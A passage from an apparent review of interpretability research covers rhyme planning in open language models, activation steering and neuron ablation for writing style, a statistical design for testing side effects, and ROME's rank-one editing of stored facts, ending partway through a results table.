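Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models, which have between 1 and 32 billion parameters. It produced the target rhyme about as often as the unsteered model produced the correct one, except in two base models that rhymed poorly even without steering. Steering at the newline had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

The result at the last word is weaker evidence of planning than a successful edit at the newline. The activation at "wing" has to represent the word, including its sound, so steering there may simply have the same effect as ending the first line with an "-ight" word. A model that did not plan ahead, and only retrieved the sound of "wing" when producing the rhyme, would respond in the same way. The newline has no sound of its own, so any rhyme information there must have come from elsewhere.

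Maar and colleagues also found how the second line gets access to the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B. Two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, attend only to the last word of the first line and the newline. In four couplets, giving these two heads their outputs from the steered model, in an otherwise unsteered model, reproduced between 59% and 93% of steering's effect on the choice between the two continuations. The heads attend to those two tokens throughout the second line but affect the predicted word only at certain points, usually near the end.

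Like injecting "green", all these edits break the couplet's rhyme when they succeed, because the first line still ends in "wing" while the second now ends in "-ight". To keep the rhyme, an edit would have to replace the planned word with another from the same rhyme family. Maar and colleagues tried this with a first line ending in "tight", steering Gemma at the newline towards either "light" or "night". The probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B, a smaller effect than they got by steering between families. They suspect that these models mostly plan a sound and that planning a particular word requires a larger model, such as Haiku.

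### A rhyme that a probe can read but an edit cannot change

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) measured reading and control separately in 14 models from three families: Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. To measure reading, they had each model complete 1,200 couplets and trained linear probes on 1,000 of them to predict the word that the model would end on. Each probe used activations from one position and one layer. The rhyme word comes about eight tokens after the newline. In ordinary text, the same kind of probe predicted a token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did. In couplets it did far better, and best at the last word and the newline.

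Probes at the newline might predict the coming rhyme well only because the newline comes after the whole first line. The first token of the second line also comes after that line, so Ma and Rui compared probes at the two positions. In Gemma-3, probes at the newline were more accurate by 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model and by 0.38 in the 27-billion one. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the advantage was indistinguishable from zero in models of up to 8 billion parameters but clear in the largest ones, Qwen3 32B and Llama-3 70B.

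To measure how much a single position controls the rhyme, they used pairs of first lines that differ in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the activations at one position from the "fear" line into the "fright" line and checked whether the second line then rhymed with "fear". In one successful case, copying the activations at the last word produced "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often the rhyme switched when they replaced the activations in all layers at once.

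| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In the ten models not shown, patching the newline switched the rhyme in at most 7% of cases. Only Gemma-3-27B has a planning site at the newline. The evidence is consistent but comes from few poems, as each of these percentages is based on five pairs of lines with 20 samples each. When Ma and Rui patched Gemma-3-27B at its most responsive layer, the rate ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. They also repeated the comparison on the largest model in each family, using steering vectors like those of Maar and colleagues and many more prompts. Steering at the newline produced the target rhyme in 85% to 95% of cases across layers 30 to 40 of Gemma-3-27B and had no clear effect in the other two models.

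Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B therefore hold a copy of the rhyme that has almost no influence on what they write. One likely reason is that attention at the newline gathers information from the word just before it, whether or not any later computation uses that information. Someone monitoring Llama-3.1-70B could use the newline to predict the rhyme, but an edit there would fail to change it.

The newline could still serve as a backup, so "unused" needs qualifying. These patches put the new rhyme at the newline but leave the old one at the last word, so their failure shows only that the last word determines the rhyme when the two differ. To test for a backup, researchers would have to stop later tokens from attending to the last word and see whether the model can still rhyme.

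Maar and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Gemma 3 27B, the one model that does use its newline. When they blocked all later tokens from attending to the newline, the model still rhymed and planned well. It did badly only when they blocked both the newline and the last word. Although writing a different rhyme into the newline changes the poem, removing the newline's contribution does little because the model can still get the rhyme from the last word. This resembles self-repair, and an ablation alone could have missed the planning site.

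### How the rhyme reaches the newline

Ma and Rui also patched Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, one layer at a time. In the early layers, patching the last word switched the rhyme and patching the newline did nothing. Around layer 30 this reversed, and the effect of patching the newline peaked at 63% in layer 33. By then the newline has its own copy of the rhyme, so patching the last word loses most of its effect.

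The copying depends on a few attention heads. Patching the output of any single head at the newline had no measurable effect. Ma and Rui then ranked the heads by how strongly they attend from the newline to the last word. One head in layer 30 puts about 99% of its attention on that word. Patching the top three heads together did almost nothing, but patching the top five switched the rhyme in 46% of cases.

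To check that these heads carry the rhyme from the last word to the newline, they used a stricter test with two runs. In the first, they changed only the last word's activations and recorded the five heads' outputs at the newline. In the second, they ran the original prompt and replaced only those heads' outputs with the recorded ones. The rhyme switched in 57% of cases, which is 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the newline in the best layer. Randomly chosen heads had no effect, and neither did the MLPs.

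Testing one component at a time finds nothing here, as with Qin and colleagues' four critical neurons, although patching these five heads leaves the text fluent. Ma and Rui measured only the rhyme, so it is unknown whether the heads do anything else. Patching 15 heads worked less well (32%) than patching five, but the best number of heads is also uncertain because it comes from the same five pairs of lines.

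### Do the earlier words prepare for the rhyme?

In the carrot couplet, the planned word changed the words that led up to it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require this kind of effect before they call something planning. The model must represent a future word, and that representation must cause it to write both the word (forward planning) and a context in which the word fits (backward planning). Under this definition, predicting a future token from the activations is not enough. In their example, a probe could predict far ahead what a model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on will output, but the model would not need to plan anything.

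Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The largest model completed couplets with a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% if words that share only a vowel sound also count. They used transcoder features to trace how the larger models do it. The model begins the second line with little sign of a plan, although features such as "rhymes with -ayed" are already active at the end of the first line. Towards the end of the second line, features appear that mark the approaching end of a line of verse. These direct attention back to the end of the first line, and the rhyme information there then moves into the second line and makes words with the right sound more likely.

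Researchers tested for forward planning by changing features at the end of the first line. They multiplied the activations of the original rhyme features by −3 and added features from a couplet with another rhyme at seven times their normal strength. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, or up to 60% counting shared vowels, and the words before the rhyme also changed.

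But a line can change without preparing for its new ending. To test for preparation, Hanna and Ameisen took two versions of each second line, one written normally and one written under steering, removed the last word from both, and had the steered model supply it. If the words written under steering had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after them, but it did so about equally often after both versions. When the researchers switched off the steering but kept the words written under it, the model returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so those words can't have done much to prepare for the new one.

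Maar and colleagues conclude the opposite, that models of every size plan backward. They also remove the last word, but they remove the first line as well. Given only "And stood for years, enduring every", a model has to complete the line without seeing the word it should rhyme with. If it produces an "-ick" word more often than chance, the earlier words in the line must have favoured that sound. All 23 models passed this test. Lines written under steering favoured the new rhyme about as strongly as normal lines favoured the original one.

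The test by Maar and colleagues is more sensitive than Hanna and Ameisen's to small contributions from the earlier words. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the model is being steered when it supplies the last word, and this strong signal could hide a small contribution. In the test by Maar and colleagues, only the earlier words point to the rhyme, so a small contribution shows up, and any rate above chance is evidence of one.

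A line can also pass that second test with very little preparation. When steered towards "-ain", Gemma 2 9B favoured ending the line with "sun and rain". "Rain" is an obvious guess after "sun and", so the model needed to look only two words ahead. Topic could also help, because first lines that end in "night" or "light" are often about darkness, and a second line on the same theme will tend to end in one of those words whether or not the model planned it. Steering lines from one rhyme family towards another partly controls for this, but an average over 85 such lines probably carries some of their topic as well as their sound.

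Hanna and Ameisen's other results suggest that Qwen-3 plans over short distances. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must choose "an" if it is going to write "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest always chose "a". Setting the features for the planned noun to zero made "an" less likely. In a minority of couplets, the largest model also had active features for a particular rhyme word just before the phrase containing it, such as "in the night". When the researchers used such features to steer prose stories, larger models more often wrote a whole phrase that suited the word. This backward planning covers a few words, whereas Haiku's "rabbit" features shaped most of a line.

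### Two small models with no plan at the newline

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot prompt to instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B. The model produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes just as well as Haiku's line.

Their definition of planning is the strictest in this group. A feature must point towards a word the model has not yet written, meaning the word is among those whose scores the feature raises most. Suppressing the feature must remove the planned word from the text, and must also change the next token and at least one other token before the planned word.

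No set of features met both conditions at any point in the line. Features that promote "habit" had an effect only just before the model wrote the word. Two groups of features were behind that choice, one for sounds such as "et" and one for compulsion, as in "had to grab" and "must". Nainani and colleagues conclude that the model improvised, combining a sound with a theme when it needed a word. Their detailed evidence on rhyme comes from this one couplet.

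The method does find planning in the same model on another task. When the model wrote a program that sorts pairs by their second element, a feature for the digit "1", which picks out that element, was active several tokens before the model wrote the digit. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket early, and the program failed its test. The negative result on the couplet therefore can't be explained by a general inability to detect planning. But the definition could miss a plan for a sound, because it counts a feature for "-it" only if "habit" is among the words the feature raises most.

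In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) at first reported that Haiku's planning site also exists in the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Gemma 2 2B never rhymed when prompted with a single line, so he used four-line prompts in which the first two lines set an example. In one of them, the third line ends in "about" and the fourth stops after "And found a hidden passage". He suppressed the features for "-out" words and injected a feature for "around", at each token position in turn. The probability of "around" was about 5 in 100 million except when he intervened at the final token of the prompt, where it rose to 46%.

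This resembles Haiku's result, but at the final token the next word is the rhyme, so there are no words in between for the model to plan. Jacopin also chose features whose output vectors are close to the embedding of a single word, and adding such a vector at the final token probably raises that word's score almost directly. With a larger set of features, his strongest result came from the model's last layer, after which the model only converts the result into scores.

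In July 2026, Jacopin corrected the paper after reviews and further experiments. In the corrected version, Jacopin describes the newline as "causally inert" in both models and calls the final token a commitment site. Jacopin still compares the paper's 70% with Haiku's 70%, but the two figures measure different things. Jacopin's is the share of 136 tests on Gemma in which the injected word's probability was highest at the final token, however low it was. That probability reached 10% in only nine of the 136 tests and stayed below one in a million in 98.

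### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models | What the researchers changed | Effect on the rhyme | Words before the rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features for words, at the newline | Injected word ends the line in 70% of cases | Change to suit the new word |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1B to 32B | Average difference between rhyme families | Works at the last word in all, strongly at the newline in two sizes of Gemma | Favour the new rhyme in all models |
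| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, 0.6B to 70B | All activations at one position | Works at the newline only in Gemma-3-27B | Not measured |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Features for sounds, at the end of the first line | New rhyme in about 40% of cases at 8B and 14B | Change, but do not favour the new rhyme |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Features for words | Only at the last step | No change |
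| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | Features for words | Only at the final token | None left to write |

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as "planning". In the Qwen-3 mechanism, the model stores the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and looks it up near the end of the second. Maar and colleagues would count this as forward planning, because changing the stored sound changes the later word. Hanna and Ameisen accept it as forward planning but find no backward planning. Nainani and colleagues' definition would usually make it improvisation, because the model doesn't represent a particular word until the last moment.

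The results also depend on where in the text the researchers intervene. Editing at the last word of the first line changes the rhyme in nearly every model, but a model could respond to that edit without planning. An effect at the final token before the rhyme shows only that an edit can change the next word. The newline is the best place to test for planning, and the open-model studies agree there wherever they tested the same model. Maar and colleagues find a strong effect in Gemma 3 27B and little or none in the Qwen3 and Llama models, as do Ma and Rui. Ma and Rui's claim that only Gemma 3 27B relies on the newline holds for the 14 models they tested, which did not include Gemma 2 9B.

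Model size explains part of the pattern. Within Gemma-3, the newline starts to matter somewhere between 12 and 27 billion parameters. But Gemma 2 9B uses its newline and Llama-3.1-70B does not, so no single size threshold applies to all models. Tokenization also differs, since Gemma treats a comma and a line break as two tokens and the other families merge them. This can't be the only cause, because the smaller Gemma-3 models split text in the same way and don't use the newline. Nobody has yet identified what in the training or design of the two Gemma models produces the effect.

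Some failures come from the choice of target. Before turning to transcoder features, Jacopin tried six other methods on Gemma 2 2B, including steering vectors and activation patching, and none made the model choose the target word. He concluded that such methods could not detect rhyme planning, but has since issued a correction limiting this claim to the versions he tested. Maar and colleagues and Ma and Rui succeeded with the same two techniques because they intervened at the end of the first line and accepted any word with the right sound, whereas Jacopin intervened at the final token and needed one particular word to rank first. Even in Gemma 3 27B, choosing a particular word is harder than choosing a sound, so his failures are weak evidence about whether smaller models store the sound.

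## Switching a whole writing style, and measuring what else changes

The rhyme experiments change one word in a text that is already a poem. Turning a prose answer into verse is a larger change, because the model has to break lines early, keep a rhythm, choose imagery and perhaps rhyme. Researchers can steer a model towards verse or Shakespearean English by adding a direction to its activations, but no published experiment appears to have isolated a component that controls verse and little else.

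### A direction from the difference of two averages

In *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024) built style vectors for Alpaca-7B, a model based on Llama-7B. For each layer, they subtracted the average activation on texts in the contrasting styles from the average on texts in the target style, the kind of subtraction Maar and colleagues later applied to rhymes. As the model wrote, they added the resulting vectors, multiplied by a strength λ, to its activations in layers 18 to 20. For Shakespearean English, they used 18,395 sentences in each style from a dataset that pairs Shakespeare's lines with modern translations. Asked to define happiness, the steered model described a state "wherein the soul is freed from the bondage of sorrow".

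The subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets, including differences unrelated to style. Suppose the target set is love poems, the other set is news reports, and the model has one direction for verse and one for love. The poems average 5 on verse and 4 on love, and the reports average 1 and 0. The difference is (4, 4), so the vector pushes the model towards writing about love as strongly as towards writing verse. If the researcher instead compares each poem with a prose version of itself, the prose averages 1 on verse and 4 on love. The difference is then (4, 0), so the vector pushes the model only towards verse.

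Konen and colleagues ran into this problem with a vector for positive sentiment that they had built from restaurant reviews. When they asked the steered model about a typical family's day in 1980, it described a delicious breakfast, a home-made lunch and a dinner with "a great variety of flavours". Both the positive and the negative reviews were about restaurants, so matching the broad subject was not enough to keep content out of the vector. Perhaps happy customers write more about the food and unhappy ones more about the service. Attempts to copy one person's style have the same problem. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) warns that contrasting an author with others who write about different topics leaves content in the vector.

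The strength of the steering also affects the text. At λ = 1, one vector for sadness made Alpaca describe a character as "sadly sadly sadly". In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026), 190 people rated texts from a Llama 3 model steered towards six emotions at eight strengths. On a scale from 0 to 7, the rating for disgust rose from 0.75 without steering to 4.86 at the highest strength, while the rating for surprise did not increase. Strength also had a large effect on how comprehensible the texts were, and the team had already excluded higher strengths because the writing became incoherent. Steering towards anger raised an automatic classifier's anger score from about 0.05 to 0.2, but it also raised the disgust score from 0.2 to just over 0.5. The classifier is only 66% accurate, so it may have mistaken some of the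 anger for disgust.

Neither study shows whether steering made the model worse at anything besides writing clearly. Konen and colleagues included 50 factual questions, such as who painted the Mona Lisa, and found almost no change in the tone of the answers, but they did not score whether the answers were correct.

### Neurons for a style and neurons for a language

Lai, Hangya and Fraser (2024), in *Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer*, looked for individual MLP neurons instead of a direction. They ran Llama 3 8B on texts in two styles, such as formal and informal, and listed the neurons with the highest positive activations for each, between 500 and 10,000 per style. They then removed shared neurons from both lists. This matters because styles share most of their neurons. When they first tried an earlier selection method, the neurons it chose for Democratic and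 Republican writing overlapped by about 95%.

Next they asked the model to rewrite sentences from one style into the other with one style's neurons set to zero. They used a classifier to check whether the result was in the target style, and GPT-2 to measure its perplexity.

| Rewriting task | Right style, intact | Original style's neurons off | New style's neurons off | Perplexity, intact | Original style's neurons off | New style's neurons off |
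|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal to formal | 80.0% | 80.5% | 76.3% | 92.5 | 104.2 | 113.1 |
| Formal to informal | 11.2% | 13.6% | 8.5% | 87.7 | 96.8 | 106.2 |
| Impolite to polite | 79.5% | 80.1% | 65.5% | 105.4 | 127.3 | 136.1 |
| Polite to impolite | 14.8% | 19.4% | 9.3% | 92.3 | 105.1 | 112.5 |

Switching off the original style's neurons improved the style by 0.5 to 4.6 points and raised perplexity by 10% to 21%. Switching off the new style's neurons gave worse results on both measures. These effects are in the direction one would expect from style neurons, but the comparison doesn't include switching off random neurons, so it's hard to tell how much of the lost fluency comes from losing these neurons in particular.

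Lai and colleagues restored fluency with a decoding method that compares the final layer's next-token probabilities with those of a slightly earlier layer. With the neurons off and this method in use, perplexity on all four tasks fell below that of the intact model. Because the method repairs fluency at the output, this result does not show that the neurons affect only style. The rewriting can also change meaning. When asked to make a negative review positive, the edited model changed a "super dry" slice into a moist one.

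Language is the best-studied comparison. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, selected neurons by how unevenly they activate across languages. For each neuron, they measure how often it is active on text in each language, convert these rates into shares that add up to one, and compute the entropy

H = −Σ (share × ln share)

If a neuron is active on 60% of French tokens and on 5% of tokens in each of three other languages, dividing each rate by their total gives shares of 0.80, 0.067, 0.067 and 0.067. The entropy of these shares is 0.72, compared with 1.39 for a neuron equally active in all four languages. Low-entropy neurons are language-specific, and switching off those for one language severely damages the model's ability to understand and write that language.

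These sets overlap too, though less than the sets for styles. Lai and colleagues cite an overlap of about 25% between Chinese and English. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024) reports more overlap between related languages, and finds no language-specific neurons in a Llama model adapted to Chinese. Damaging a language seems easier than improving one. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) reports that these neurons don't help a model carry skills from one language to another.

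A language is easier to target than verse because nearly every word, and often the script, identifies it. Verse shares most of its vocabulary with prose, and some of its features, such as rhyme, appear only at certain points.

### The search for a verse component

The closest thing to a switch from prose to verse comes from Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*. At each layer of Llama 3.1-8B, they trained a nonlinear classifier f to recognise a concept from the activations x. They then computed

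M = average of ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ

and took its top eigenvector, which is the direction along which the classifier's output changes most. Adding a multiple of this direction at every layer made the model answer ordinary questions in verse. One answer had short stanzas and occasional rhymes, such as "pain" with "strain".

Beaglehole and colleagues support the poetry result with sample answers, whereas they report average ratings for translating code. The samples show that adding a fixed vector at each layer can be enough to produce verse, but not that this leaves the model's other abilities unchanged. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights* points out that a steering vector adds the same offset whatever the model is writing. Rhymes belong only at the ends of lines, so the rest of the model must still work out where to put them. The vector may therefore act much like a request for a poem,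 which other components then compose.

Some components handle a narrower part of verse. The end-of-line features that Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen-3 also cause the model to end the line. They are the closest known thing to a line-break component, but a model can break lines without writing anything else a reader would call poetry.

Figurative language and structure are harder than vocabulary to separate from the rest of a style. Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, divided an author's style into seven aspects. For each aspect, a language model rewrote a sample of the author's text with the goal of changing only that aspect, and they subtracted the rewrites' average activation from the original's. GPT-4.1 judged 200 rewrites for each of six aspects and found that the intended aspect changed most in 98.5% of the vocabulary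 rewrites, but in only 50.5% for figurative language and 25.5% for structure. Poems paired with prose versions written by a model would probably have the same problem, so a "verse" direction built from them would also contain some tone and vocabulary.

In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the resulting directions also all pointed partly the same way. When Tran and colleagues removed the shared part, 60% of the pairs pointed in opposing directions, so strengthening one aspect would tend to weaken the other. Steering with the remainders alone moved the text away from the author's style. The shared part could be a general direction for the author, but Tran and colleagues acknowledge that it could instead come from the habits of the model that wrote the rewrites.

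In *Atomic Literary Styling*, Enkhbayar (2025) looked for literary neurons by comparing GPT-2 Medium's activations on Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* with those on an imitation by GPT-4. Of 32,768 neurons in the later layers, 27,122 differed significantly between the two texts. Zeroing 50 of the neurons that differed most raised a style score from 0.793 to 0.997, although zeroing just one lowered it.

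This is weak evidence. The score combines short words, sentence length and commas, and the experiment used only three prompts. The paper reports its largest effect size as about 1.4 in the text but 3.12 in the tables. It also reports 156 overlapping segments from the story, about three times as many as 14,000 words could fill. When 83% of neurons differ between two texts, the difference is a poor guide to which neurons matter for style. Enkhbayar similarly concludes that neurons active on good prose do not necessarily help the model write it.

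Two other recent papers use sparse autoencoders to target broader writing habits than verse. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) uses autoencoder features to steer a model towards one user's style, and *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) searches 82,944 features for ones linked to recurring habits in generated books.

### A test for a "poetry" component

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in Llama 3.1-8B that seems to turn prose into verse. She should test it on prompts she did not use to find it, and measure at least the following behaviours.

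| Behaviour | Score | Result if the direction controls only verse |
|---|---|---|
| Verse when the prompt asks for a poem | Share of answers that readers call verse | Falls when she suppresses the direction |
| Verse when the prompt asks for prose | The same | Rises when she amplifies it |
| Rhyme | Share of lines that rhyme with a nearby line, by a pronouncing dictionary | Changes with verse |
| Metre | Share of lines that fit the answer's commonest stress pattern | Changes with verse |
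| Line breaks | Share of lines that end before the sentence does | Changes with verse |
| Imagery | Readers' choice between two answers, without knowing which is edited | Changes with verse |
| Arithmetic and facts | Share of correct answers, in any form | No change |
| Code | Share of programs that pass their tests | No change |
| Refusals | Share of dangerous requests refused, and of harmless ones answered | No change |

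She needs both kinds of request because general damage can also stop a model from writing poems, but it is much less likely to make the model answer a request for a business letter in couplets. She needs separate scores because a single poetry score could hide a component that does something simpler. If amplifying the direction changes line breaks but not rhyme, metre or imagery, she has found a line-break component. Good free verse should still score low on rhyme and metre, so she should first check all four scores on poems and prose by human writers.

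When scoring arithmetic, she should accept a correct number inside a rhyming answer and record the verse separately, so that a change of format isn't mistaken for a loss of ability. She should also check automatic judges against human ratings. Diallo and colleagues found a mean correlation of 0.776 between human and automatic ratings of text quality, but the individual correlations ranged from 0.157 to 0.985.

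The researcher also needs a matched random component. For a direction, this is a random vector of the same length at the same layers. For a set of neurons, it is the same number of random neurons from the same matrices, with similar activations. One random choice could be unusually harmless, so she should try many. If the candidate were no different from 19 random components, it would have a larger effect than all of them 1 time in 20. A direction for another style, such as formality, would be a stricter control, because it would show whether any strong change of style has the same side effects.

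A researcher should test several strengths, both positive and negative. Tran and colleagues found that their style score peaked at a strength of about 0.5, and that above this the text's similarity in meaning to the original dropped sharply. If she tests only a weak setting, she may miss the side effects, and if she tests only a strong one, she may mistake general breakdown for a side effect. When she compares two candidate directions, she should set their strengths so that both produce the same verse rate. Otherwise the weaker one will seem to have fewer side effects merely because it changes the text less.

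Finally, she should ablate candidates in pairs as well as singly and calculate

interaction = (effect of removing both) − (effect of removing A) − (effect of removing B)

If removing either component alone lowers the verse rate by 2 points and removing both lowers it by 30, the interaction is 26 points, and the two are probably backups for each other. Ten candidates form only 45 pairs, so testing every pair is manageable. These tests can still miss a larger group, like Qin and colleagues' four neurons, so she should also remove all the candidates together.

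### How many test items are needed

Say the intact model solves 80% of the arithmetic problems and the researcher wants to be able to detect a fall to 77%. If she gives the intact and the edited model separate sets of problems, each set needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23] / (0.80 − 0.77)² ≈ 2,900

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%. The 0.84 gives her an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (80% power). The bracket adds up the random variation in the two models' answers. Because the difference is squared, a fall half as large requires about four times as many items. Lai and colleagues' smallest improvement, from 80.0% to 80.5%, would require almost 90,000 items per condition to detect reliably with separate sets.

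Giving both models the same problems can be much cheaper. Most easy problems will be easy for both models and most hard ones hard for both, so these tell her nothing about the edit. Only the problems on which the models differ count. If b is the share that only the intact model solves and c the share that only the edited model solves, the fall is b − c, and

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

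| Only the intact model is right (b) | Only the edited model is right (c) | Problems needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | about 600 |
| 10% | 7% | about 1,470 |
| 18.4% | 15.4% | about 2,940 |

Accuracy falls by 3 points in every row. The last row assumes the two models' answers are unrelated, in which case testing both on the same problems has no advantage. An edit that leaves most answers unchanged is closer to the first row. The researcher can estimate b and c from a small pilot run. If the model chooses its tokens at random, some answers will change without any edit, so she should also run the intact model twice and measure how often its answers differ.

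The edit may have hurt arithmetic even if the test does not detect a drop. With 600 shared problems and the figures in the first row, the margin of error is about 2.1 points either way. If she measures a drop of 1 point, the true change could be anywhere from a gain of 1.1 points to a loss of 3.1. To claim that the edit does not meaningfully harm arithmetic, she should decide in advance how large a loss would matter, then show that the largest loss in the range is smaller than that.

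Studies with human readers need the same planning. Diallo and colleagues calculated before their study that 190 participants would give a 95% chance of detecting a small effect. But they had only 19 prompts, and adding readers does not show how an edit affects the output on other prompts.

### Correcting for many comparisons

If the researcher tests arithmetic, facts, code and refusals at five strengths each, she makes 20 comparisons. Each has a 5% chance of a false alarm when the edit does nothing. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is

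1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so each result must meet a threshold of 0.25%. She then needs about 1,150 shared problems instead of the 600 in the first row, and about 5,600 in each separate set instead of 2,900. If she chooses one strength beforehand, using other prompts, only four comparisons remain. Each then has a threshold of 1.25%, and she needs about 860 shared problems.

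Holm's method gives the same protection and detects at least as many effects. It sorts the results from smallest to largest p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the edit has no effect. It then compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19 and so on, and stops at the first that fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits only the expected share of false alarms among the reported effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% × 1/20, the second with 5% × 2/20 and so on, and accepts every result up to the last one that passes.

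Suppose the three smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.006, and the rest are above 0.05. Only the first is significant under Bonferroni and Holm, while all three are significant under Benjamini–Hochberg. Benjamini–Hochberg is more lenient, so it suits a broad search for side effects that the researcher will test again on new prompts. Bonferroni or Holm is better suited to a final claim that the edit harms a particular ability.

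This choice can change a study's conclusion. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which tested rhyme planning in open models, registered in advance which results would count as planning, as improvisation or as something in between. Two drops in the rate of natural rhymes matched the in-between pattern, but neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the outcome for rhyme remained improvisation.

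## Side effects of editing stored facts in the weights

Most research on lasting edits to a model's weights concerns single facts, such as the city where a building stands, because facts are easy to state and check. With ROME, the best-known editing method, a researcher can calculate how much an edit to one fact will change the edited matrix's output for another fact.

### Finding where a model recalls a fact

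In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, completes sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They used a form of activation patching called causal tracing. They ran the same prompt again with random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so that the model could no longer identify the subject. They then restored activations from the unaltered run one at a time, each at a single token and layer.

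The tracing effect is how far this raises the probability of "Seattle". Across 1,000 facts that the model knew, the probability of the right answer averaged 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the noisy one. Restoring the residual stream helped most in the late layers at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, and in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. Restoring layer 15 at that subject token recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss.

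At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Both figures come from restoring about ten neighbouring layers at once, because restoring a single layer's MLP output had almost no effect. Causal tracing therefore pointed to a group of layers rather than a single decisive one.

### The rank-one update

Meng and colleagues treat an MLP's down-projection W as a memory in which the input vector is a key (unrelated to the keys in attention) and the output vector is a value. They hypothesize that the key at the end of "Space Needle" identifies the subject, and that the value encodes the model's stored information about it. To change the Space Needle's stored location to Paris, ROME takes three steps.

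1. Find the key k\*. Run several texts that end in "Space Needle" after different random openings, and average the keys at the last token.
2. Find the new value v\*. Keep the weights fixed and use gradient descent to search for an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris". A second term in the search keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to the original.
3. Change W so that it turns k\* into v\* and disturbs other keys as little as possible.

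The third step has an exact solution. Let r = v\* − Wk\* be the wanted change in the output, Δ the change to W, and K a matrix with the other keys as its columns. The researcher wants the Δ that satisfies Δk\* = r and makes ‖ΔK‖², the total squared disturbance, as small as possible. The standard method for minimising under a constraint gives

ΔKKᵀ = Λk\*ᵀ

for some vector Λ. Writing C for KKᵀ and choosing Λ so that Δk\* = r gives

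Δ = r (k\*ᵀC⁻¹) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

C is the covariance of the keys, computed without subtracting their mean and up to a constant factor that cancels. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 keys taken from Wikipedia text. The update is a column multiplied by a row, which makes it a rank-one matrix and gives Rank-One Model Editing its name. In GPT-2 XL they applied the update at layer 18, and each edit took about two seconds.

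### How much of an edit reaches other facts

Multiplying Δ by the key k′ of another subject gives the side effect:

change at k′ = r · (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k′) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The fraction is the share of the edit that leaks to the other subject. The leak is a multiple of the same vector r, so it tends to push that subject towards the same new answer, "Paris".

Suppose C is the identity matrix, k\* = (1, 0) and k′ = (0.6, 0.8). The numerator is 0.6 and the denominator is 1, so 60% of the change leaks. Now suppose ordinary text contains many keys like k′, so that C gives the direction of k′ ten times the weight of the perpendicular direction. The leak falls to about 9%. ROME's edits therefore leak much less into directions that are common in Wikipedia text than into rare ones.

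To measure leaks, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert. For each statement, they also ask the model about neighbours, other subjects that share the original answer, such as other buildings in Seattle. They chose neighbours because the keys of these subjects should be close to k\*, where the formula predicts the largest leaks. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 edits, each made to a fresh copy of the model.

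| Method | New fact preferred | New fact preferred, reworded prompt | Neighbours still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |

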